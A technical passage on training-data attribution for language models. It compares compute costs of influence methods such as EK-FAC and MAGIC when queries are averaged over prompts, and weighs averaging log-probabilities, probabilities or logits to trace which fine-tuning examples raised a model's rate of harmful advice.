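Suppose the developer has eight 80 GB GPUs, which have room for about 40 solved query gradients beside the model. Scoring 500 prompts then takes 13 passes through the training data, or 130,000T for 10,000 training examples, compared with 10,000T for a single pass. The rank-32 compression that Grosse and colleagues used would shrink the 500 gradients to about 110 GB and avoid the extra passes, but it adds approximation error. The mean gradient fits in memory uncompressed, so it needs only one pass.

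Averaging does not reduce the memory needed for the EK-FAC matrices, which Quirke and colleagues put at many times the memory for the model's parameters. On one machine with eight GPUs, the largest model for which they completed an EK-FAC attribution had 14 billion parameters, compared with 72 billion for plain dot products between gradients.

### When the training gradients are already on disk

If the developer stores the training gradients, as in LESS, the N·T term disappears from every query after the first. She still has to load the stored gradients for each batch of queries, and averaging barely changes the loading time. *LoRIF* gives timings for a store of 233,000 training examples and a batch of 1,000 queries. With an earlier method, LoGRA, the batch took 211 seconds, and loading the projected gradients took 96 percent of that time. Replacing the queries with their mean could have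 saved at most the other 8 seconds or so.

Averaging matters more when the store is small, because loading then takes up less of the total time. Keeping each projected gradient as a rank-1 matrix cut loading time about fortyfold and total time to 11 seconds, about 5 of which went to loading. An approximation of the curvature that needs less computation brought the total to 7 seconds. *LoRIF* also keeps the query gradients in rank-1 form, which does not suit a mean, but the developer can keep the mean as a full matrix and still do less arithmetic than for 1,000 separate queries.

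Heo and colleagues compress further, keeping one bit for each coordinate of a training gradient plus a scale for each layer. As in QLESS, they leave the query gradient unrounded, so averaging stays exact. Their method stores less than 16 KB per training example, yet its scores followed those of uncompressed EK-FAC about as well as the scores of competing methods that used over 100 times the storage. A million training examples would take less than 16 GB, the size of a single uncompressed gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model.

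Whether a store is worth building depends on how many questions the developer will ask. Bergson can either save the gradients for later queries or stream the training data once and keep only the scores for queries fixed in advance. Streaming needs little disk space and no compression, so it suits a single averaged query. But people rarely know all their queries in advance, as Wang and colleagues point out, and each new question about the career-advice model would take another 5,900T.

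### Differentiating through the whole training run

For some methods, the calculation is feasible only with averaging. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative of the measurement function with respect to each training example's weight without using the inverse Hessian. It does this by differentiating through every step of training, from the last to the first.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the loss on an example with value z is ½(θ − z)². Training takes two steps with learning rate 0.1. The first step uses example a with z = 1 and moves θ to 0.1. The second uses example b with z = 3 and moves θ by 0.1 × (3 − 0.1) = 0.29, to 0.39. The measurement function is the value of θ after training.

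The backward pass starts at the end with the query gradient, which is 1. The second step added 0.29 to θ, so b's score is 0.29. That step multiplies any small earlier change in θ by 0.9, because a model that starts closer to 3 moves less. The pass therefore multiplies the query gradient by 0.9 before it reaches the first step, and a's score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Without a, θ would have ended 0.09 lower, at 0.30.

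The query gradient enters this calculation only as the starting value, and every backward step is linear in the value passed to it. If a second prompt has the measurement function 3θ, its backward pass starts with 3 instead of 1, so both scores triple. Starting with the mean, 2, gives 0.18 and 0.58, which are exactly the averages of the two prompts' scores. The argument is the same as for influence functions, except that each example's effect on the final parameters comes from the training run instead of from B.

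The backward pass needs the model's state at every training step, and saving them all is impractical for a large model. Bergson can instead save a number of states proportional to the square root of the number of steps. For 900 steps, that would mean saving about 30 states, then rerunning each stretch of 30 steps when the backward pass reaches it.

Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute needed in practice at three to five times that of training for each measurement function. Querying the 44 prompts separately would therefore take as much compute as 132 to 220 training runs, while querying their average would take 3 to 5. For 500 prompts, separate queries would take 1,500 to 2,500 runs' worth, which is getting close to the 5,900 runs of leave-one-out retraining.

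The Bergson documentation lists the same compute for MAGIC, 3 to 5 training runs, and about 1 to 2 for EK-FAC and TrackStar, a more heavily compressed influence-function method. Ilyas and Engstrom report the reverse order for a small image classifier, where TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as one MAGIC query. Averaging still saves compute for MAGIC in their comparison, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the running times of TRAK and EK-FAC stay roughly constant.

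MAGIC also needs more than the final model. The developer has to rerun the fine-tuning with the data order and all other random choices fixed, and the training procedure has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples produce well-behaved changes in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth version of a standard procedure can take work.

### What the extra compute buys

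Quirke and colleagues also included TrackStar and SOURCE in their GPT-2 comparison of MAGIC with EK-FAC, and they averaged the scores over 50 separate test texts. SOURCE is intermediate between MAGIC and influence functions. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the training gradients as constant within each.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | 95% interval |
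|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ± 0.015 |

This benchmark especially suits MAGIC. The retraining runs kept the data order and the batches the same and only set the loss of the removed examples to zero. They therefore measured what would have happened in one particular run, which is what MAGIC computes. EK-FAC doesn't account for the order of the training examples, so it can't predict effects that depend on it. The developer's question about the model that gave 45 harmful answers is also about one particular run. If she wants to know what her data would do in a fresh run, the gap between the methods is probably smaller.

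*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found that the high scores don't carry over to long training runs. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. During the backward pass, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. At 0.5 percent, it would exceed the largest number a 32-bit format can hold after about 18,000 steps, and 44.7 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Clipping the derivative made the scores finite, but their linear datamodeling scores in two runs were 0.22 and 0.17, which they could not distinguish from chance.

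The method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, attributed only the next 100 steps, and got scores between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 at 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so length may not be the only cause. A plain dot product between gradients at a single checkpoint, which is close to what LESS computes, scored near zero on the same tests.

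The developer's fine-tuning run is closer to the short case, since one pass over 5,900 examples in batches of 32 takes 185 steps. Ilyas and Engstrom reached a correlation of 0.97 on a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters when they removed a random 1 percent of the data, but the predictions got worse as they removed more.

Lee and colleagues also compared the rankings of identical training examples across runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The pattern by type of data did repeat across runs. For example, worked examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful examples. Averaging over prompts can't remove the variation between runs, because all the prompts share one training run. The developer would have to average over several runs as well, which the averaged query makes practical. Five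 runs with one averaged query each would take as much compute as 15 to 25 training runs, far less than one run with 44 separate queries.

The best test of MAGIC with an averaged query comes from Quirke and colleagues. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered biosecurity texts out of its pretraining data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from such texts. The query was the average loss over part of a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge. They used MAGIC to rank individual tokens by how much they contributed to good performance, removed the top 10 percent and retrained. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10 percent.

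The ranking clearly picked out tokens that mattered, but the effect is modest. A rise of 0.062 in the average loss corresponds to a 6 percent drop in the typical probability of the correct answer. Quirke and colleagues don't report an EK-FAC ranking for the same query, so it's unclear whether that method, which takes less compute, would have found the same tokens.

### What the average hides

A mean query gives the developer one number per training example, without the separate prompt scores behind it. In the two-parameter example, a's average score of 2 came from scores of 6, 0 and 0, but 2, 2 and 2 would have given the same average. If one prompt is responsible for a high score, the score may reflect an oddity of that prompt. If all 44 contribute, the training example probably teaches the model something general about giving harmful advice. Without the separate scores, she also can't compute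 a standard error to judge whether 44 other prompts would have given a similar result.

She can recover part of this by solving once more, this time with the summed gradients of the 100 highest-ranked training examples, to estimate the whole group's effect on each prompt. For a group containing only example a, the solve turns (−2, 0) into (−0.5, 0), and the negative inner products with the three query gradients are 6, 0 and 0. The check takes 144T + S, or 1,144T with the iterative solver, compared with 44,000T for solving 44 queries separately. It doesn't show which examples in the group affect which prompts.

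A check on the ranking itself is to split the prompts into two random halves and compute a mean query for each. The average of the two scores is the overall score, so she loses nothing by doing this, and the correlation between them shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of prompts. If ρ is the correlation between the halves, the expected correlation between the full ranking and one from an equally large new set of prompts is

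2ρ / (1 + ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula from psychological testing, and it assumes that both halves measure the same thing equally well. With ρ = 0.6, it gives 0.75. Splitting the prompts into four groups of 11 also makes a dominant prompt easier to spot, because one group's score will be much larger than the others.

### Between one query and hundreds

The developer can also group her prompts by content. Suppose she sorts them by five topics and three levels of severity and computes one mean query for each of the 15 combinations. With 15 solves, she can then get exact scores for any topic, any level or any other union of these groups by averaging the stored scores, weighted by group size. With EK-FAC the solves take almost no compute, but the 15 solved gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 210 GB.

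If the developer's prompts have no natural groups, she could form groups from the gradients. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) uses an approximation of the inverse Hessian with a rank of about 50, so about 50 numbers per gradient are enough to compute an influence score. Finding the directions for this approximation takes Hessian-vector products but no separate solve for each prompt. She could cluster her prompts by these numbers and average the gradients within each cluster, so that prompts that respond to the same training examples end up in the same mean. A rank of 50 discards most of the curvature information, so it's safer to use the short vectors only for grouping and compute the scores with a better approximation.

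Badó and Fenech cluster training examples instead of prompts, and their results suggest how much accuracy clustering can lose. Their method's error comes from the spread of the gradients within a cluster and from inaccurate solves. The error from the spread can be large. On the image classifier ResNet-18, the approximate results had a rank correlation of only 0.75 with the exact ones, which rose to 0.94 with 50 clusters. Clustering prompts introduces the same spread error if the developer uses a cluster's mean in place of each prompt in it, but not if she only wants the score of the cluster's average.

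In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the separate scores of 500 queries from far fewer than 500 MAGIC passes. One backward pass through training, called a replay, can start from any weighted combination of query gradients and returns the same combination of the queries' scores. They run 50 or 100 replays with different combinations and estimate each query's scores as the closest mixture of the results. Finding the mixture takes one additional pass per replay, which carries derivatives forward through training.

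They compared several ways of choosing the combinations. The simplest uses each replay for a single query, and another draws the weights at random. SPELL, one of their own methods, chooses the weights so that queries with large and small effects count about equally. The table gives the average linear datamodeling score over the 500 queries after removing 1 percent of the training data, for a language model with 92 million parameters and for an image classifier.

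| Method | Replays | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single queries | 50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Single queries | 100 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Full MAGIC | 500 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

SPELL reached less than 40 percent of full MAGIC's score with a tenth of the replays, and about half of it with a fifth of the replays. Separate scores are therefore hard to get with little compute, whereas the score of the average takes one replay and needs no approximation. SPELL with 100 replays still predicted the language model's individual outputs better than EK-FAC did in the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, although the two tests used different models and data.

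The experiment also provides evidence that a few queries can dominate an average. MAGE, the other method Chen and colleagues propose, is designed to reproduce the full table of scores as closely as possible. With 100 replays on the image classifier, its relative error was 0.16, so it captured 97 percent of the total squared influence, but its average score on individual queries was only 0.34. This can happen only if a minority of the 500 images accounts for most of the squared influence, and the average loss over all 500 would mostly reflect that minority. The language model showed a weaker version of the pattern, with 72 percent captured and an average score of 0.43.

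A developer with enough compute for ten replays can use both the average and the sketch. She can give every prompt the same weight in the first replay, which yields the exact scores for the mean, and use the other nine for combinations chosen to tell the prompts apart. The estimates for the separate prompts will be rough, but their average will still equal the exact result of the first replay, because that result is one of the measurements used to compute the estimates.

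## Averaging log-probabilities, probabilities or logits

A single averaged query gives the exact mean of the per-prompt scores for whatever quantity the developer picks, so the result is only as useful as that quantity. The choice is easiest to study when each prompt has one fixed answer that counts as the behavior. Suppose she rewrites her 44 career questions so that the model answers each with one word. For "Should I resign before I find another job?", the harmful answer is "Yes", and p is the probability that the model gives it. She can compute p without sampling answers, then average log p, p, or the logit f = log(p/(1 − p)).

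### The same gradients with different weights

The gradient of log p is ∇p/p. The logit equals log p − log(1 − p), so its gradient is ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p), or ∇p/(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

∇p = p · ∇log p = p(1 − p) · ∇f

and therefore ∇f = ∇log p / (1 − p). All three mean query gradients are weighted sums of the same n gradients:

- mean log p: (1/n) Σₖ ∇log pₖ
- mean p: (1/n) Σₖ pₖ ∇log pₖ
- mean logit: (1/n) Σₖ ∇log pₖ / (1 − pₖ)

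The weights are positive numbers that depend only on the trained model, so each average takes one solve. The forward pass before each backward pass already gives p, so the developer needs no extra computation to find the weights. She can run one backward pass per prompt and add the gradient to three running totals, one for each average, with that average's weight.

| p | Weight in mean log p | Weight in mean p | Weight in mean logit |
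|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

With a single prompt, the choice of average doesn't change the ranking, because it only multiplies every training example's score by the same positive number. The same is true if all the prompts have the same p, so the developer should first check how much her 44 probabilities vary. If they all lie between 0.3 and 0.6, no prompt has more than twice the weight of another in any of the three averages, and the rankings will probably be similar.

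### What each average measures

The mean of p is the behavior rate, the expected share of harmful answers if the model answers each prompt once. The mean of log p is the log of the geometric mean of the probabilities, since exp((1/n) Σ log pₖ) is the nth root of their product. The mean logit is the log of the geometric mean of the odds p/(1 − p).

For three prompts with p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.47, the geometric mean is 0.17, and the mean logit converted back to a probability is 0.31. If the lowest probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.467, but the geometric mean drops to 0.04 and the logit version to 0.09. A single prompt on which the behavior is very rare can therefore pull the mean of log p far down, even though it produces hardly any of the harmful answers.

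The logit is most sensitive to changes in p when p is near 0 or 1. A rise of 0.001 in p raises the logit by 0.004 when p is 0.5 and by 0.1 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The same rise increases log p by 0.1 when p is 0.01 but by 0.001 when p is 0.99.

The log of the mean p differs from the mean of log p. Its gradient is the gradient of the mean p divided by the mean p. That divisor is the same for every training example, so the log of the mean p ranks the examples exactly as the mean p does. The only difference is that its scores give the relative change in the rate.

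### Three prompts and two training examples

Suppose one more copy of training example A would raise log p by 0.02 on the prompts with p = 0.9 and p = 0.5 and leave the third prompt unchanged. Suppose also that one more copy of example B would raise log p by 0.10 on the prompt with p = 0.01 and leave the other two unchanged.

| Measured quantity | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log p | 0.0133 | 0.0333 | B |
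| Mean p | 0.0093 | 0.0003 | A |
| Log of mean p | 0.0199 | 0.0007 | A |
| Mean logit | 0.080 | 0.034 | A |

A's entry is (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02)/3 for the mean p and (0.02/0.1 + 0.02/0.5)/3 for the mean logit. A ranks first under both, but for different reasons. Under the mean logit, 0.067 of A's 0.080 comes from the prompt with p = 0.9, where the model already gives the harmful answer nine times out of ten. Under the mean p, A's score is split more evenly, with 0.006 from the prompt with p = 0.9 and 0.003 from the prompt with p = 0.5.

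### The argument for averaging p

The argument for averaging the probability p is that the developer wants to know what raised the behavior rate, which is the mean of p over her prompts. An influence score is the first-order change in the measured quantity, so the score on the mean p is the first-order change in the rate.

The conclusion depends on three assumptions. Her prompts must represent the questions that real users ask, as they must for the other averages. The fixed answer must be the whole behavior, which is true for a one-word answer but rarely for open-ended advice. The change in the data must be small enough for a first-order estimate to be accurate.

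The last assumption can fail badly, because p can't go below 0 or above 1. If the logits change in proportion to the number of added copies, A and B would raise the rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Added copies | A, estimate from mean p | A, if logits shift linearly | B, estimate from mean p | B, if logits shift linearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
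| 50 | 46.7 | 16.0 | 1.7 | 20.1 |

The estimates are close for one copy. For 50 copies, the estimate for A is impossibly high, because the two prompts that A affects can add at most 20 points to the rate. The estimate for B is twelve times too small, because the probability on its prompt rises from 1 to 61 percent. The ranking of A and B also reverses. A developer can rely on the mean p to judge single training examples, but may get the wrong order when planning to add or remove a tenth of the dataset.

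### The argument for averaging logits

TRAK measures the logit because linearizing it turns the training loss into the loss of a logistic regression. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that found the linearization relatively accurate, especially for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their derivation needs the logit to be close to linear in the parameters, but doesn't show that the logit is closer to linear than log p or p.

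Suppose the model can give only two answers, "Yes" and "No", with raw outputs s₁ and s₀. The probability of "Yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₀)), and its logit is s₁ − s₀. If the raw outputs are linear in the parameters, so is the logit, but p and log p are nonlinear functions of the logit. A developer who uses the Gauss-Newton matrix already assumes that the raw outputs are linear. With more than two answers, the logit is s₁ − log Σ e^sⱼ, where the sum runs over the other answers. This logit is nearly linear only if one of those other answers is much more likely than the rest.

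How much curvature p and log p have depends on where the prompt starts. For a small shift Δ in the logit, the second-order term relative to the first-order term is

- for log p: −pΔ/2
- for p: (1 − 2p)Δ/2
- for the logit: 0

Therefore, when the behavior is rare, log p is almost as linear as the logit, while p is strongly curved. At p = 0.5, the second-order term for p vanishes, but log p has some curvature. Near p = 1, both flatten out.

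For single training examples, the curvature of the measured quantity hardly matters. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse-Hessian solve with a covariance. They sample many parameter settings near the trained model and measure how the loss on a training example and the measured quantity vary together. In an expansion of this covariance, the leading term is the ordinary influence score, which dominates as the training set grows. The next term contains the second derivatives of the measured quantity. The expansion uses a Gaussian approximation that they call invalid for neural networks, so it supports the conclusion only loosely.

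Kreer and colleagues' method would also make the three averages easy to compare, because the developer could compute log p, p and the logit from the same forward passes. Averaging over prompts still works, since a covariance is linear in the measured quantity. They found the method about as accurate as EK-FAC on an image classifier but less accurate on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters.

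*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) gives weak evidence for linearity on the logit scale. The paper retrained models on hundreds of random halves of the data and compared their outputs with predictions from summed influence scores, using logits for classifiers and log-probabilities for a language model. Outputs and predictions roughly followed a joint Gaussian distribution, in which the expected output is a linear function of the prediction. A probability close to 1 can't follow a Gaussian distribution, because it can barely rise. Some departures from the Gaussian pattern remained on two of the three datasets, and the predictions explained only part of the variation in outputs.

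But even a perfectly linear measure can be the wrong one to average. Moving one prompt from p = 0.999 to 0.9999 and another from 0.5 to 0.91 raises each logit by about 2.3. The first change prevents or causes about one harmful answer per 1,000, and the second about 400. If the developer cares about the rate, the mean logit is a poor target, but the separate logits are good for predicting the rate after a large change.

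She can get these from the group check described earlier, which takes one solve for all the examples she plans to remove. The inner products with the 44 logit gradients estimate the shift Δₖ in each prompt's logit, and the predicted rate is

(1/n) Σₖ σ(fₖ + Δₖ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a logit back into a probability. In the table of added copies, the two "if logits shift linearly" columns come from this formula. It can't predict a rate above 100 percent, but it still adds up the effects of the examples in the group, so it doesn't correct for near-duplicates.

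### The arguments for averaging log p

Most work on language models measures log p, partly because training minimizes −log p. The query gradient is then minus the gradient of the training loss on the prompt and its answer, so the same code can compute training gradients and queries. But the influence formula doesn't require the measured quantity to resemble the loss. Park and colleagues say the right output function depends on the setting, and Kreer and colleagues define influence for any quantity that depends on the parameters. The good record of log p in studies of single prompts isn't evidence for choosing it over p or the logit, which would have produced the same rankings there. Matching the loss is a reason to average log p only if the developer wants to know what changed the average loss.

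Numerical range is another reason. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.5, the whole answer has probability 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The weights pₖ in the mean p would then all be zero, while log p is a harmless −139. However, the developer can avoid the problem without averaging log p. The log of the mean p gives the same ranking as the mean p, and its gradient is

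Σₖ wₖ ∇log pₖ, with wₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

She can compute each weight by subtracting the largest log p from all the log-probabilities before taking exponentials. The weight wₖ is the share of all expected harmful answers that comes from prompt k. In the three-prompt example, the shares are 64, 35 and 0.7 percent.

The best argument for log p is that it can measure changes in behaviors still too rare to observe. If a harmful answer has probability 10⁻⁶, the developer will almost certainly not see it in 440 samples, but any training example that makes it ten times more likely still produces a clear change in log p. Part of this advantage comes from computing probabilities instead of sampling, and averaging p provides that part too. If every prompt has p = 10⁻⁶, the mean of p and the mean of log p give identical rankings.

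When the prompts differ, averaging log p gives heavy weight to rare cases. A gain of 0.001 in p counts 90 times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9. To justify this weighting, she needs a reason to expect a rare behavior to grow. The table of added copies provides one: if logits shift linearly, B overtakes A by the time 50 copies are added, and the mean of log p was the only average that put B first. So log p is useful as an early warning when she expects to train on much more data of the same kind. It is less useful for explaining the 45 harmful answers out of 100 that she already has.

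If rare cases should count more because they are more dangerous, it is safer to multiply each pₖ by an explicit severity and average the products than to average log pₖ. Averaging log pₖ gives rare answers more weight even when they are harmless. The severity-weighted average still takes one solve.

### Prompts where the behavior is almost certain

Suppose the developer has ten prompts with p = 0.999 and one with p = 0.5. The behavior rate is 95 percent, and nearly all the harmful answers come from the ten saturated prompts. If a training example shifts the logit of every prompt by the same small amount, the prompt with p = 0.5 accounts for 96 percent of the resulting change in the mean p, 98 percent of the change in the mean of log p, and 9 percent of the change in the mean logit.

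Averaging p or log p gives almost no weight to the saturated prompts. This is correct for small changes, because removing one training example won't noticeably change an answer that the model gives 999 times out of 1,000. But a developer who wants to bring the rate down needs to know which training examples make the harmful answer so likely on those ten prompts, where the logits have to fall by 6.9 to bring its probability down to 50%. The gradient of the mean p contains almost no information about those examples, while the mean logit counts all eleven prompts equally. The logit is therefore the best of the three for saturated prompts.

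As p approaches 1, ∇log p shrinks by the same factor that its weight 1/(1 − p) grows, so a large weight does not by itself imply instability. Rounding can still cause a problem, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability above about 0.99999997 becomes exactly 1 and the weight becomes infinite. The developer can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of the other answers to get 1 − p, instead of subtracting p from 1.

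The mean logit can also give a misleading ranking when only a few prompts are saturated. A training example that makes the model even more certain on one of them may outrank another that makes its responses harmful on several prompts where it was undecided. Reporting the saturated prompts separately, with their own averaged query, avoids mixing these two effects.

### A 200-token answer

For longer answers, the developer has to decide whether to sum or average the tokens' log-probabilities. The sum is the log-probability of the whole answer. Kou and colleagues average this sum over their 100 solved problems without dividing by length, so longer solutions contribute more terms. Klochkov and Liu divide by the number of tokens.

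Dividing the sum over an answer's tokens by the number of tokens doesn't change the ranking of training examples for a single answer, but it can change the ranking a lot for an average over answers of different lengths. If one answer has 10 tokens and another has 200, the long answer supplies 200 of the 210 terms in the sum. With the per-token mean, each answer counts for half, so a token in the short answer has 20 times the weight of a token in the long one.

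The effect on the size of the query gradients depends on how similar the token gradients are:

| Token gradients, each of length 1 | Sum, 10 tokens | Sum, 200 tokens | Mean, 10 tokens | Mean, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pointing the same way | 10 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated to one another | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

If the gradients of an answer's tokens are unrelated, the long answer dominates under the sum and the short one dominates under the mean, each by a factor of 4.5. Dividing by the square root of the length would balance them. Real answers lie somewhere in between, so no single rule is right for all of them. The easiest solution is to write fixed answers of about the same length, so that the sum and the mean give nearly the same ranking.

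The mean p fails this test. Suppose two 200-token answers have average token log-probabilities of −0.65 and −0.70. Their total log-probabilities are −130 and −140, so the first answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. The gradient of the mean p is then almost exactly the gradient of that one answer, and averaging over 44 prompts achieves nothing. The gradient is still correct for the mean p, but the mean p is no longer a useful measure of the behavior. An answer with probability 10⁻⁵⁷ will never appear word for word, so its probability is a poor measure of how often the model gives harmful advice.

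The logit of the whole answer doesn't help either. When p is this small, 1/(1 − p) is practically 1, so the mean logit is practically the same as the mean of log p. For language models, Park and colleagues instead treat each predicted token as a separate classification and add up the tokens' logits. This sum weights the tokens differently from log p. Suppose 180 of the 200 tokens have probability 0.99 because the preceding words make them easy to predict, and the other 20 have probability 0.3. If a training example shifts the logits of all tokens equally, the 20 uncertain tokens account for 89 percent of the change in log p but 10 percent of the change in the sum of logits.

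Harmful advice probably depends on a few choices, such as whether the answer begins with encouragement or a warning. These choices tend to fall on uncertain tokens, so log p is the better choice for long answers. The sum of token logits may suit TRAK, whose approximation to the training loss builds on it, and Vary and colleagues also use it for TRAK on text. But they test the resulting scores against the negative cross-entropy loss, so even there the quantity of interest is a log-probability.

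### One behavior, many wordings

The model can usually express the same harmful advice in many ways. If W is the set of wordings that count as the behavior, the rate on a prompt is P = Σ p(w) over all w in W. Probabilities add up in this way and log-probabilities don't, which is the strongest point in favor of p. The gradient is

∇P = Σ p(w) ∇log p(w)

so each wording counts in proportion to how often the model uses it.

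Suppose a model can word a harmful response to a prompt in two ways, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.0001. One training example doubles the probability of the rare wording, and another raises the probability of the common one by 5 percent. Averaging log p over the two wordings gives the examples scores of 0.35 and 0.02, which ranks the first far ahead even though it adds only 0.0001 to the rate and the second adds 0.02. Averaging logits gives the same wrong ranking, with scores of 0.35 and 0.04. The developer can still use a log or a logit if she adds up the probabilities first and transforms the total P.

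Using a single wording to represent the behavior is risky with any of the three quantities. A training example may lower the probability of one wording from 0.4 to 0.3 and raise that of another from 0.05 to 0.15. The total stays at 0.45, so the behavior rate doesn't change. But log p, p and the logit of the first wording all fall, so the example gets a negative score, as if it reduced the behavior. Its score would be positive if the developer had picked the second wording.

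When there are only a handful of wordings, she can list them and add their probabilities. For 200-token answers, she can't list enough wordings to cover a noticeable share of the total probability. Restricting the model to one-word answers solves the problem for her 44 rewritten questions, but it measures a narrower behavior. The model may say "No" when it must answer in one word and still give reckless advice in a paragraph.

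### What retraining experiments show so far

Kou and colleagues built their new dataset from scores on the mean log-likelihood, and Engstrom and colleagues used log-probabilities to select pretraining data. Both found gains in accuracy after retraining, so log p can be a useful stand-in for a rate. But none of the retraining experiments on averaged queries described above compares the three averages, so we can't tell whether p or the logit would have done better.

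The evidence for logits is similar. Park and colleagues used the sum of token logits to trace facts in a language model with 300 million parameters. They removed the training texts with the highest TRAK scores for questions that the model answered correctly, then retrained it. Accuracy on those questions fell by 34 percent, compared with 10 percent after removing the texts that shared the most words with the questions, and 12 percent after removing the texts that the benchmark dataset lists as stating the facts. A score based on logits thus predicted a change in accuracy on questions with short answers. The experiment did not compare logits with other measurement functions.

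Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report much worse results. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples and scored each example by its influence on the loss of a harmful answer. When harmful examples made up 8 percent of the data, the score ranked one first for at most 21 percent of the test prompts. Comparing the models' internal representations ranked one first for at least 96 percent.

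Li and colleagues blame this partly on the definition of influence. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by 91 percentage points with the harmful data and hardly changed with the harmless data. They conclude that parameter changes need not reflect changes in behavior. This is correct, but their observation concerns the length of the parameter change. An influence score measures the change along the query gradient, and two changes of equal length can have very different components in that direction.

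The choice of log p over p or the logit of the whole answer also can't explain their failures. They queried one test prompt at a time, so all three would have ranked the training examples identically. Their results are a reason to doubt the scores themselves on fine-tuned models, and averaging differently can't fix scores that are wrong for every prompt.

### An experiment that would settle it

The standard benchmark, the linear datamodeling score, can't distinguish the three choices because it compares ranks separately for each test prompt. Switching from log p to p multiplies all the predictions for a prompt by the same positive number and applies an increasing function to the actual outputs, so no ranks change. Averaging the outputs over several retrained models can change a few ranks, but the comparison has to use averages over prompts to show a real difference.

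Much of the necessary data already exists. Vary and colleagues released the outputs of their retrained models:

| Dataset and model | Random halves of the data | Training runs per half | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 2,000 |
| QNLI questions, BERT | 400 | 20 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2 articles, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 481 |

For CIFAR-10 and QNLI, the stored output is the logit of the correct class, which can be converted to p or log p, but only before averaging over training runs. A researcher could pick groups of 50 test items with widely different probabilities and use each group's mean p for every random half as the behavior rate. She would then score the training data with three averaged queries per group, one each for log p, p and the logit, and check which set of summed scores best predicts the mean p. WikiText-2 is less suitable because its test items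 are whole articles, whose probabilities are too small to be meaningful.

Random differences between training runs would not spoil the test. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the variance between runs on the same data is 3.4 times the variance caused by the choice of data. This noise lowers a correlation by 23 percent with five runs per half, but by only 4 percent with all 40. The noise is much smaller on QNLI. The variance ratio may differ for averages over 50 test items, but the researcher can estimate it from the same files.

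However, all these retraining runs leave out half the data, and the answer may depend on the size of the change. For very small changes, scores on the mean p should predict the mean p best if the scores are accurate. For large changes, scores on the mean logit or log p may predict it better because of the curvature of p. The developer can test smaller changes with her own fine-tuning run. She would rank her 5,900 examples with each average, using half of her 44 prompts, and remove either the top 59 or the top 590. After retraining, she would compute the mean p on the other half of the prompts. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, eight runs per condition give a standard error of half a point for the difference between two averages. Testing the three averages and a random-removal control at both sizes would take 64 fine-tuning runs.

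Before starting, she should check how well the three rankings correlate. If they agree almost perfectly, the experiment will probably show little difference between them. If they disagree, and the mean p works best when she removes 59 examples but not when she removes 590, curvature is the likely explanation, and she should choose the average according to how much data she plans to remove. If log p works best at both sizes, curvature can't be the reason. The approximate solve may instead be less accurate for the few prompts that dominate the mean p, in which case she would need a better solver before trusting any score for the rate itself.

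## Estimating the gradient of a behavior rate from sampled answers

The developer's 45 percent comes from sampled answers that a judge marked as harmful or not. The answers are whole paragraphs of advice, so there is no fixed wording whose probability she could average. She can still estimate the gradient of the rate from the same answers.

### The score-function gradient

On one prompt, the behavior rate is P = Σₐ p(a)v(a), where p(a) is the probability of answer a and v(a) is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Only p(a) depends on the parameters, and ∇p(a) = p(a)∇log p(a), so

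∇P = Σₐ v(a) ∇p(a) = Σₐ p(a) · v(a) ∇log p(a)

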